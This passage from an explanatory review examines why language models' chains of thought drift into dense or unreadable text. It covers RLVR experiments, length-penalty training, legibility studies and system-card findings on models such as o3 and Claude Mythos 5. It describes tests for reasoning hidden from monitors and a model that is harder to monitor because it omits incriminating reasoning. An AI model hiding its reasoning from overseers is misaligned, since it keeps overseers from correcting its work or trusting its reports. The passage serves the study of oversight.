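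DAPO has a model attempt each problem many times (here, 64 or 128) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the group provides no training signal. The researchers chose weak models so that an easy, inexpensive task could stand in for a hard, unfamiliar one.

Since nobody can calculate drift for real text, the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three other small models, fine-tuned to follow instructions, then guessed the writer's final answer. They didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A guess counted as successful if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

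The table gives accuracy on held-out problems and the difference in legibility between the two kinds of training. A negative difference means the RLVR-trained model was harder for readers to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
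| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility difference, other runs as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The two accuracy figures before training reflect the base models' tendency to answer a question, then invent another and answer that too. The reward depended on the last answer, so a model could earn much more by learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller calculate that this accounts for around two-thirds of Qwen's improvement, and they classify Qwen's training as sharpening. Before training, Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer at any point, so the researchers infer that these models learned something new.

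The legibility results fit the hypothesis. RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Matching the two versions for accuracy didn't remove the effect. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded so rarely that training had few successes to reinforce.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can even make chains of thought easier to monitor, although the effect depended heavily on the training data. It linked the gains to sharpening.

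### How large and how certain the effect is

The legibility differences are hard to interpret because they are areas under a curve. They seem to be totals across the ten cutting points rather than averages. If they were averages, Qwen's 0.56 would require a gap of about 60 percentage points at every cut, including the early ones, where readers have very little information. If they are totals, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of only 2 or 3 percentage points, probably larger near the end of the text.

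Sullivan and Koller's published examples also show mild drift. In one problem, John takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100. The RLVR-trained Llama called this "the total cost of the dog" but still calculated the discounted grooming price correctly. In another, it wrote that Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backward, but the model received the full reward because the answer is right.

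Anyone can follow these solutions despite the slips. Supervised fine-tuning didn't eliminate such errors, and a Gemma model trained on human solutions reached a correct answer through the line "15 - 15 = 5". Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift they observed is far less severe than in the worst published reasoning from much larger models.

The readers had only half a billion to about one billion parameters, and models that small are easily confused. A more capable reader might have followed both kinds of text equally well. The test also hid the question from the readers, whereas a real monitor would see the full conversation. If a model leaves out a number because the question already gives it, a reader that can't see the question will struggle to follow the reasoning. Finally, supervised fine-tuning taught models the short, regular style of GSM8K's solutions, which may be unusually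 easy to continue.

The explanation based on new tasks relies on one comparison between Qwen and the other two models. Qwen also comes from a different developer, has more weights and was far more accurate from the start, and any of these differences could matter. The test for new behavior is also weak because it only measures how often the base model answers correctly. A model that fails on most attempts may still succeed on one in a hundred, and with 128 attempts per problem, RLVR could then improve it by sharpening alone.

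*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much different training pressures contribute to the spread of a trait. Applying this method to unusual phrasing would test the explanation more directly.

Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their chains of thought. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem greatly lowered the probability of the original answer, typically by 0.6 or more for the RLVR-trained Llama models. So the models' answers depended on the chains of thought that contained the odd phrasing.

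### Whether separate runs drift apart

The RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models followed reasoning from other runs of the same model less well than the fine-tuned ones did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a second model trained on the same problems might be a poor monitor. Networks that learn to communicate in separate pairs can similarly develop different codes.

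The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, however, because they all learned to imitate the same solutions. RLVR runs could therefore understand one another less well without having diverged much. The other runs also seem to have had some advantage over outside models as readers, since the legibility gap was smaller for them in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma. The readers differed in too many ways for this to be strong evidence, but it suggests that separate runs may share part of their drift. Comparing how well each model read its own chains of thought with how well it read those of other runs would have tested this more directly.

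### Harder problems and a change of language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tests more cleanly whether difficulty causes drift, because it varied the problems while keeping the model the same. The model was an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same size Sullivan and Koller used. The researchers trained it by RLVR on mathematics problems translated into Korean and counted how many words of its reasoning were Korean.

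After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, 94 percent of the words in the model's GSM8K solutions were still Korean. When the training also included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 percent, and most of the other words were English. Accuracy on a more difficult test rose from 27 to 47 percent. The harder problems also introduced new material, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. Still, the result supports Sullivan and Koller's account and agrees with their finding that Qwen drifted little when trained on GSM8K alone.

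In the same study, a three-billion-parameter Llama trained on Ukrainian problems occasionally wrote its reasoning in English, and those attempts were correct more often. Training rewarded them, so English became more frequent, and by the end Ukrainian had fallen from 83 percent of the words to 0.3 percent. When the researchers restricted sampling to likelier words, English was too rare to spread. The model's reasoning stayed about 82 percent Ukrainian, but its accuracy was 64 percent instead of 71.

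The model drifted toward a language that it handled better and that many more people can read. Sullivan and Koller's measure would still count this drift as large, since people rarely answer a Ukrainian question in English. But they doubt whether mixing languages is true drift, because bilingual people do it too. The Korean and Ukrainian results are therefore stronger evidence of a link between difficulty and drift than of a link between difficulty and unreadable text.

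These results also bear on the third theorem, which Sullivan and Koller didn't test. Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch to English but reduced the gain in accuracy. DeepSeek also reported lower accuracy when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which such a reward restored the intended language without reducing accuracy. The theorem is compatible with both outcomes because it concerns the highest reward that any model could reach within a limit on drift, and none of these models was close to that maximum.

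## How pressure for short text makes it harder to read

RLVR alone doesn't favor one wording over another that works equally well, but adding a length penalty favors the shorter one. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) propose in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that this kind of pressure helps explain why recent models write such dense prose. They counted hard-to-read features in text from 14 models, then trained a small model with a length penalty to see whether its grammar would change.

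### Features that slow a reader

Clark and colleagues chose features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples in the table come from models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it slows people |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "verified red against the original" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |
| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches", nine words later |
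| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a familiar noun |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Inanimate subjects of verbs that usually need a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | The reader expects a living subject and has to look for another meaning |

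The researchers used a second measure of rare wording, the surprisal of each word given the two before it, which brought the total to seven measures.

Most of these features save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it on your calendar", and "bites" can replace "causes an issue". Long dependencies, where related words are far apart, are an exception because they don't make a sentence shorter. But they may be easier for a model to handle than for a person. Small networks also learn more easily when related words are close together, but a large trained model can look back over a long text and lose much less of it than a person relying on memory.

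Clark and colleagues did not test readers, so their evidence of difficulty all comes from the earlier experiments. Their counts also include a lot of ordinary, readable English. "The job you hate" is easy to read, "money market funds" is a standard name for a product, and the examples of nouns used as verbs include "mirrors" and "categorize". A high count is therefore only a rough sign that people would struggle with a text.

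### Chats, coding sessions and essays

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and three from the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family.

Twelve models each held ten conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40. The nine stronger models also looked for bugs in five software projects, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated owner. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments. The researchers compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to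 12.

All nine stronger models used rare wording and inanimate subjects more often than people did, but the human figures for both features come only from the student essays. In the other two settings, the researchers used the human texts to define which word pairs were rare, so they couldn't score those texts for rarity, and they didn't count inanimate subjects in them. Teenagers probably write more simply than most adults who write for a living, which would exaggerate the gap. But the researchers left the students' spelling mistakes in, and a misspelled word tends to create a rare pair, which would narrow the gap in rare wording.

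In conversation, most of the nine also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" than the subtitles. The researchers adjusted dependency length for sentence length, so long sentences alone don't explain the longer dependencies. The difference in stacked nouns could partly reflect the topics, since the conversations covered subjects such as saving for a house, which film characters rarely explain.

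### Translating to Japanese and back

To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it on the calendar", the model could have said the same thing more plainly. However, translation programs favor common phrasing, so a person's distinctive writing would probably come back plainer too.

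The small models provide a partial check on this problem. Translation changed text from the Llama models and from Olmo's base and instruction-following versions the least. For almost all the stronger models, it reduced rare wording in all three settings. It also mostly reduced nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that", but object relatives with "that" became more common. Stacked nouns and long dependencies mostly decreased in chats and coding sessions but changed little in essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges create more need for compression than single essays.

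The result for relative clauses should be treated with some caution. Japanese has no equivalent of this "that", so translating into Japanese removes the evidence of whether the model used the word, and in the translation back, the program determines whether "that" appears. The comparison with subtitles avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

The three versions of Olmo have the same number of weights, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of training. The excess of rare wording over the translated text grew from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model, where it was as large as in the frontier models. Pressure for brevity could explain the increase, but so could Sullivan and Koller's account, in which drift comes from learning to solve new kinds of problems.

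### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

The trend toward dense writing has already reversed in one model family. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (the seven measures in each of the three settings), and in eight of them the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes a separate analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by models and people on 9,974 topics. The gap between model and human word frequencies was 19 percent smaller for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5.

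*Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. One early tester of the new model complained that frontier models in general were both verbose and hard to follow. Only three of Clark and colleagues' 45 coding sessions ended early because the replies had become too long, but all three were with Opus 5, so dense sentences evidently don't guarantee a short reply.

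Clearer writing doesn't have to cost more either, because a model can save far more tokens by skipping unnecessary steps than by leaving out words such as "that". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs 40 percent less to run on typical work than Opus 5. Lower prices account for part of this, but Oberoi also cites more efficient use of tokens. A tester at GitHub found that Opus 5.5 solved more tasks than Opus 5 in less than half the steps.

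### Training a small model to save tokens

Clark and colleagues' second experiment tested whether a length penalty can change a model's grammar. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model structured descriptions of events and trained it to write each one as an English sentence. For an event in which he mails a book to the kids, both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were correct. The reward was

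R = c · f − λ · n

where c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it is a single, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, n is its length in tokens and λ is the penalty per token.

With λ = 0.01, a correct eight-token sentence scores 0.92 and a correct nine-token one scores 0.91. The difference is small, but the shorter of two correct sentences always scores higher. Like DAPO, the training method compares a group of attempts, here 16 sentences per event, so when all 16 are correct, their scores differ only because of length.

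The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained three models with each combination, for 24 runs in total.

Without the KL penalty, every run with a nonzero length penalty ended with a near-total preference for the shorter form. In the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the models left it out more than 98 percent of the time. People use both forms and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

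In the runs with neither penalty, use of the shorter form ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random seed. So training on correctness alone could eliminate the normal variation between forms, though the reward did not determine which form remained. All nine runs with a length penalty settled on the shorter form, which would happen only about once in 500 tries if each run were equally likely to settle on either form.

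The KL penalty made the shift more gradual. Clark and colleagues show that, for two equally correct forms, the ideal result of training multiplies the original model's odds of using the shorter one by

exp(λΔ/β)

where Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the strength of the KL penalty, which they set to 0.04. Suppose the original model uses each form half the time and the shorter one saves a single token. The three nonzero length penalties would then raise its share to 56, 68 and 92 percent. With β = 0, no such balance exists, and the shift can continue for as long as training does.

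### How far the preference spread

The researchers also tested constructions that had not appeared in training, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the short and long versions of a sentence.

| Construction | Shorter form | Longer form | Tokens saved | Shift toward the shorter form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
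| Related | spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | 1 | Yes |
| Unrelated | the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without the KL penalty |
| Unrelated | ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | 1 | No, already near the maximum |
| Unrelated | went out to buy milk | went out in order to buy milk | 2 | No |
| Unrelated | a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | 2 | No |

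The model learned to drop "that" in new places, but it didn't learn to save tokens wherever it could. The last two constructions would each have saved two tokens, more than any construction in the training set, yet the model's preference didn't shift for either. The one unrelated construction for which it did shift resembles a trained one. "The old house's roof" and "mailed the kids a book" both avoid a preposition by moving a noun phrase forward, which may be why the preference carried over.

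All the shorter forms are normal English, and some are no harder to read than the longer ones. But dropping "that" can briefly mislead a reader. In "knew the answer was wrong", "the answer" looks at first like the thing somebody knew. This training directly targeted only one of the seven measures from the first experiment, object relatives without "that", so it provides no direct evidence that a length penalty produces stacked nouns, inanimate subjects or nouns used as verbs, such as "calendar".

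The experiment also couldn't have produced a private code, because a sentence counted as correct only if it contained every phrase from the event word for word, each in its proper grammatical role. The agents in *GlossoGen*, which did invent new expressions, were not checked on their wording in this way.

### Do length penalties explain frontier models?

Clark and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. They couldn't observe the frontier models during training, which they acknowledge would be the ideal way to identify the cause. They suspect RLVR in particular because earlier research found that training on human ratings tends to reward longer answers, so pressure for compression more likely comes from automatic checks of correctness.

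*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties as a primary way to make reasoning more efficient. But these penalties vary widely, and some would put little pressure on wording. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a penalty that stays at zero until a response nears the maximum length, then grows steadily to 0.1. If that final stretch were 4,000 tokens long, each token in it would add 0.000025 to the penalty, a four-hundredth of the smallest nonzero penalty in the Qwen experiment. A response that ended before that stretch would have no penalty to reduce by dropping words such as "that".

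Technical vocabulary could also explain some of the density. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of coding agents, with typical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". Deng found that many of the words already existed in technical fields he didn't know well, and points out that a model can use terms from more fields than any one person knows. A model that combined these terms would produce many rare word pairs even without a length penalty.

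Claudish is dense English, not a new code. Deng says that people familiar with the style can understand it immediately, and he has caught himself using "byte-identical". For an overseer, dense English is a much smaller problem than a code whose words have private meanings, but reading it still takes time and attention, especially when there is a lot of it.

Shorter text can also be easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as part of legibility, because long, repetitive reasoning burdens people and makes weaker models worse at oversight. A length penalty could help readers by removing repeated steps, but it could also hurt them by removing the words that connect steps. The Qwen experiment tested only small changes within single sentences, so it can't show which effect would be larger in a long chain of thought.

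Clark and colleagues analyzed only the final message in each turn, leaving out the models' hidden reasoning and, in the coding sessions, anything the models wrote between actions. Developers have a commercial reason to make final messages clear, because customers read them. Hidden reasoning has fewer human readers, and the survey's length penalties are meant to shorten it. If such penalties make language denser, the effect should be stronger in the hidden reasoning than in the final messages.

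## Unreadable reasoning in released models

Most developers keep their models' full reasoning private, so outsiders can rarely check whether it is denser than the final messages. Outsiders can read the reasoning of models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's. For other models, they depend on excerpts from outside testers and on system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

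### DeepSeek's mixed languages

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The model became good at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and often mixed languages.

DeepSeek changed two things for R1, which it released at the same time. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, such as English for an English question. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered accuracy but kept it because people preferred the result.

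The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the mixture was a better language for reasoning. When training rewards two things, a model may give up a little of one to get more of the other. A model may also handle some problems better in the language it knows best, as the Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems did in English.

The remedy didn't completely eliminate language mixing. DeepSeek V3.2, a later model also trained with a language reward, still occasionally uses a Chinese phrase in its English reasoning. For example, it uses 至少 ("at least") where that meaning fits the sentence.

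### Legibility ratings for 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) rated the legibility of reasoning from 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, the larger ones tended to be less legible. Reasoning also became less legible on harder questions, which fits Sullivan and Koller's idea that models drift when they have to learn something new.

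On the study's scale, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Small models trained on R1's output scored about 3.3. R1's score is surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, given that DeepSeek trained R1 to be readable. Either that training did little, or the ratings mostly measured something other than mixed languages.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful, by cutting off the reasoning once its legibility fell below a threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. If that is a proportional drop, a model with 60 percent accuracy would fall to about 28 percent.

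The models evidently relied on something in the removed text, but it may not have been the illegible part. Cutting off a chain of thought also removes any later readable steps and leaves the model less text in which to work out the answer. Cutting readable chains of thought at the same points would show how much of the drop in performance comes from shortening alone.

Other researchers doubt that R1 writes this way very often. Some who have read a lot of its reasoning say it is usually ordinary English, and they suspected that the companies running the model for the study had set it up badly. Jose's response seems to have persuaded at least one of them that a bad setup couldn't explain all of the results, but that critic remained skeptical of the ratings for R1.

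### A forecast that readable reasoning would soon disappear

R1 also appears in *In About A Year, We Might Lose The Ability To Detect If...*, an undated article by Saleem on the technology site Wccftech. The article summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. In its example, R1 was counting carbon atoms in a chemistry problem and wrote "come tally said Frederick would have 10 +1 =11 carbons", which gave the correct answer. The calculation is readable, and the words around it seem to add nothing.

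An unnamed OpenAI researcher told The Information that the reasoning of most leading models would become an illegible mess in about a year. Saleem describes an Anthropic study from June 2025 as recent, so the researcher probably meant mid-2026. The forecast was wrong about at least some leading models, since Anthropic found mostly coherent reasoning in Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026.

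Saleem also cites a finding by Alibaba's Qwen team that about 20 percent of the words in a chain of thought account for most of the reasoning, and concludes that the other 80 percent can become illegible. That doesn't follow. Words such as "the" and "so" contribute little to the reasoning in human writing too, yet they stay readable.

### The vocabulary of o3 and its successors

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, is the best-known case of odd vocabulary. One excerpt from its reasoning reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". o3 also used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text when answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

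METR, an independent evaluator, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that resemble o3's reasoning and include some of the words that recur there, such as "marinade" and "illusions". Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that about one in 180 tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in a non-Latin script, compared with about one in 6,000 for GPT-5. The foreign words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck repeating itself.

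A researcher who helped measure o3's vocabulary reported that its oddities came from two stages of training. During the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, words gradually changed meaning, but the model didn't repeat them endlessly. One reader compared the result to phone notes in a personal shorthand that had changed until nobody else could follow it. The repetition appeared mostly after later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on examples that included reasoning. So training directly on the chain of thought doesn't always make it more readable.

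### Claude Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports illegible reasoning during reinforcement learning. In a few training environments, when the model worked for a long time, it started using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. This was the most notable finding after other Claude models summarized several hundred thousand transcripts from the training and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts.

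The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, Mythos 5's reasoning on the puzzle began in understandable language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of the episodes with long reasoning. The published excerpt is full of words joined by hyphens, arrows, card symbols and skulls.

A reader who knows solitaire can understand parts of it. The puzzle seems to resemble FreeCell, in which the player can store single cards in a few empty cells. On that reading, "{6♠ J♦ 9♥}-FULL-💀💀" means that these three cards fill every cell, so the plan fails. In another fragment, "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL", the model rejects storing the eight of hearts because no cell is free.

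A longer string is also decodable:

t8-col-⟸-K♣→t2-⟸-t2-dug-⟸-4♥3♣→5♣-⟸-t1-dug

If "t" followed by a number is a column of cards and "⟸" means "requires", the string is a chain of dependencies. Building column 8 requires moving the king of clubs to column 2, which requires clearing column 2. Clearing it requires moving the four and three onto the five of clubs, which requires digging through column 1. The string looks like a plan rather than noise, though a reader would need to see the cards to check it.

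Other parts of the reasoning are less useful. The model calls the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", swears in German and ends with a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". Even if every symbol has a meaning, few people could follow pages of this quickly enough to supervise the model.

Anthropic's summary of the training review describes the model's thinking as generally dense, full of jargon or telegraphic, and almost completely illegible only in rare cases. Its account of the review gives no overall rate for unreadable reasoning and suggests no cause.

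The card contains a hint about the cause. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the findings with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview listed legibility among the areas where Mythos 5 had become worse. It also wrote that Anthropic had expected some of the declines as likely results of decisions made to improve the model in other ways. But it didn't specify whether the decline in legibility was among those expected, or what the decisions were.

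The problem also appeared outside training. In about 2,900 test sessions, a judge model gave Mythos 5 clearly higher scores for "illegible thinking" than Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one mild example, Mythos 5 was checking a backup file and wrote ".bak证明 original dead=7", switching to the Chinese for "prove" mid-phrase. This apparently means that the backup proves there were originally seven dead items.

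Dense reasoning didn't always hide how the model had solved a problem. Anthropic used an OpenAI test of mathematics and physics questions that have a limited number of known solution methods. When Mythos 5 answered correctly, a judge model found one of those methods in its reasoning about as often as it did for other recent Claude models. These questions are very different from the long card puzzle, so the two findings are compatible.

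### Other system cards from 2026

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had described the model's reasoning as consistently understandable. Anthropic was concerned that readable text might still carry hidden information, for example in the choice between a numbered and a bulleted list.

To test whether Mythos Preview relies on information hidden in the word choice or punctuation of its reasoning, Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the base model. It trained one on 9,000 of Mythos Preview's chains of thought for mathematics problems, and the other on the same chains of thought paraphrased by Claude Sonnet 4. Paraphrasing should erase most of the hidden information, so the second copy should do worse if the model relies on it. The two copies scored very similarly on mathematics problems.

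Anthropic concluded that people could probably understand most of the useful information in these chains of thought. The chains came from an earlier version of the model that had already gone through most of its reinforcement learning.

The scores could have been similar even if Mythos Preview had used a private code, because the first copy might have failed to learn it from so few examples, just as Roger's models failed to learn the name code. The test also covered only mathematics without tools, so it might have missed a habit that developed in long puzzles.

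Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a partial improvement over Mythos 5, whose reasoning had drifted into dense notation near the end of training. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training and didn't clearly see the same drift. The closest cases were single foreign characters in otherwise coherent reasoning.

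However, the review relied mostly on summaries by Claude Opus 4.8, and a summary can turn odd notation into clean English. In separate behavioral tests, Opus 5 still produced more illegible thinking than Opus 4.8. Early users also noticed occasional "glitchy" passages, which often switched temporarily to another language.

Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many capability tests, so strong performance doesn't seem to require Mythos 5's notation. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 5 trained on the same card puzzle. If it didn't, it may have had less opportunity to develop such notation.

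OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, from September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it controls its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The decline OpenAI describes therefore comes from omitted information rather than strange language, and OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

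### What the unreadable passages might be

Researchers disagree about what unreadable passages are. They could be a private code that helps the model reason, or habits left over from training that no longer serve a purpose. They could also be shorthand learned from people's notes, or the result of drift, in which words change because nothing in training keeps them fixed. These explanations can all be right about different passages.

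The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that most unreadable reasoning is human shorthand, using DeepSeek V3.2 as an example. 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As it worked, the model began dropping verbs and spaces and writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". DeepSeek had trained it with a length penalty, so these changes could look like the start of a more efficient language.

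But the abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with full words. People abbreviate to save letters, so a model that imitates their notes would abbreviate too, whether or not that saves tokens.

A spelling mistake supports this explanation. In another chain of thought, a model wrote 也不知到 where it should have written 也不知道, roughly "also don't know". The last characters, 到 and 道, sound the same, so someone who types Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text people had typed.

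The token counts are good evidence that training hadn't refined these abbreviations to save tokens, but they come from short passages in one kind of puzzle. Dropping verbs does save tokens, so a length penalty could encourage it even if the style originally came from people, much as one encouraged dropping "that" in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

1a3orn argues that efficient training should favor readable English. If strange text is a less efficient way to reason, it costs developers money and reduces rewards, so both the expense and the lower rewards should discourage it. People working on hard problems often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they add it to their language rather than replace the language with it. 1a3orn expects reasoning to get denser as models improve, but thinks English can carry much more information than models now put into it.

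However, notation alone can make text hard to follow. Mythos 5's arrows and card symbols are just the kind of addition to ordinary language that 1a3orn describes, yet Anthropic called the result incomprehensible.

### Whether later models became less odd

1a3orn first said that o3 was an old model and that the reasoning of newer models seemed less odd, or not odd at all. Others replied that the excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's, and that GPT-5.3-Codex uses more foreign words than its predecessors. 1a3orn called this good evidence and suggested that OpenAI had trained the later models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, they could have inherited its vocabulary without any new training pressure to use it. After seeing how common the odd words were, 1a3orn also dropped an earlier suspicion that researchers had picked out very rare examples.

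The researcher who had helped to measure o3's vocabulary disagreed, arguing that rewarding only the outcome in reinforcement learning makes words drift in meaning unless developers prevent it. If so, readable reasoning may show only that a developer trained the reasoning itself, directly or by accident.

Anthropic's models provide some support for that view. According to participants in the debate, Anthropic has said that it rewarded reasoning directly in its earlier models and trained later ones on their predecessors' reasoning. In several recent models, the system that assigned rewards also received the reasoning by mistake in some episodes. Anthropic acknowledges an "inadvertent influence on model reasoning during training" in the card for Mythos Preview. The legible reasoning of Claude models is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does when developers leave the reasoning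 alone.

Another participant objected that this argument could explain any observation, because illegible reasoning would count as evidence of natural drift and legible reasoning as evidence that the developer had intervened. To this participant, models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other developers seemed much more readable than o3, and some were more capable. It would be surprising if all of those developers had prevented the problem and only OpenAI had not. OpenAI trained o3's reasoning directly, and the result was less readable.

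The objection is a good reason to doubt that reasoning as strange as o3's is the normal result of reinforcement learning. It is weaker against the milder claim that word meanings drift somewhat without intervention, because small changes can be hard to notice in fluent text. 1a3orn accepts that a model might use a word such as "watchers" for whatever grades its work, but regards this as jargon, well short of a new language. The other side is more concerned that a monitor might misread familiar words, and never claimed that models invent new languages from nothing.

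Training could also spread a useless habit, because an odd phrase that happens to appear in many correct solutions can become more common without contributing to any of them. Repetition seems to fit this explanation. In one excerpt, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which would be a very inefficient way to reason. Models have also seemed confused when users put o3's odd words in a prompt, though a model may treat those words differently when they appear in its own reasoning.

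### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Deleting odd passages, or replacing them with plain English, would have different effects under each explanation. So would following the words through training.

| Explanation | Passages deleted | Plain English instead | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or the text gets longer | Odd usage spreads as it raises the reward |
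| Leftover habit | Little change | Little change | Odd usage spreads or persists without helping |
| Human shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The style resembles human notes from early on |
| Aimless drift | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy holds | Separate runs change different words, with no gain in reward |

Deleting the illegible text is informative only if the researchers also control for length, since a model may benefit from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. Replacing the text requires a reader who understands it, and a bad translation would make human shorthand look like a private code. According to the researcher who defended the study, paraphrasing the illegible sections restored the model's performance in some of Jose's cases, so the useful content of those passages, at least, didn't depend on the strange wording.

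Anthropic could repeat its paraphrasing test on Mythos 5's reasoning about the card puzzle. If an accurate English version worked just as well, the notation would be shorthand or the product of drift. If the English version worked only at much greater length, the notation would have an advantage, even though parts of it are decodable. The test would need a model that can already read the notation.

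Settling the dispute about developers' influence requires a different experiment. A developer could train several copies of one model on the same problems, hiding the reasoning from the reward system in half of them. The original model would need to have never learned from an earlier model's chains of thought, or even the copies with hidden reasoning could inherit a readable style. If words drifted only in those copies, that would support the view that developers' training has kept reasoning readable. If both halves stayed equally readable, that would strengthen 1a3orn's view.

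Researchers could also learn more from existing models if developers published which stages of training used the chain of thought. For example, if Anthropic had removed an accidental influence on reasoning before it trained Mythos 5, that could explain why the model's reasoning was less legible than Mythos Preview's. Opus 5's partial recovery in legibility would then need a separate explanation, such as different training problems or renewed pressure on its reasoning.

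## Whether overseers can still read drifted text

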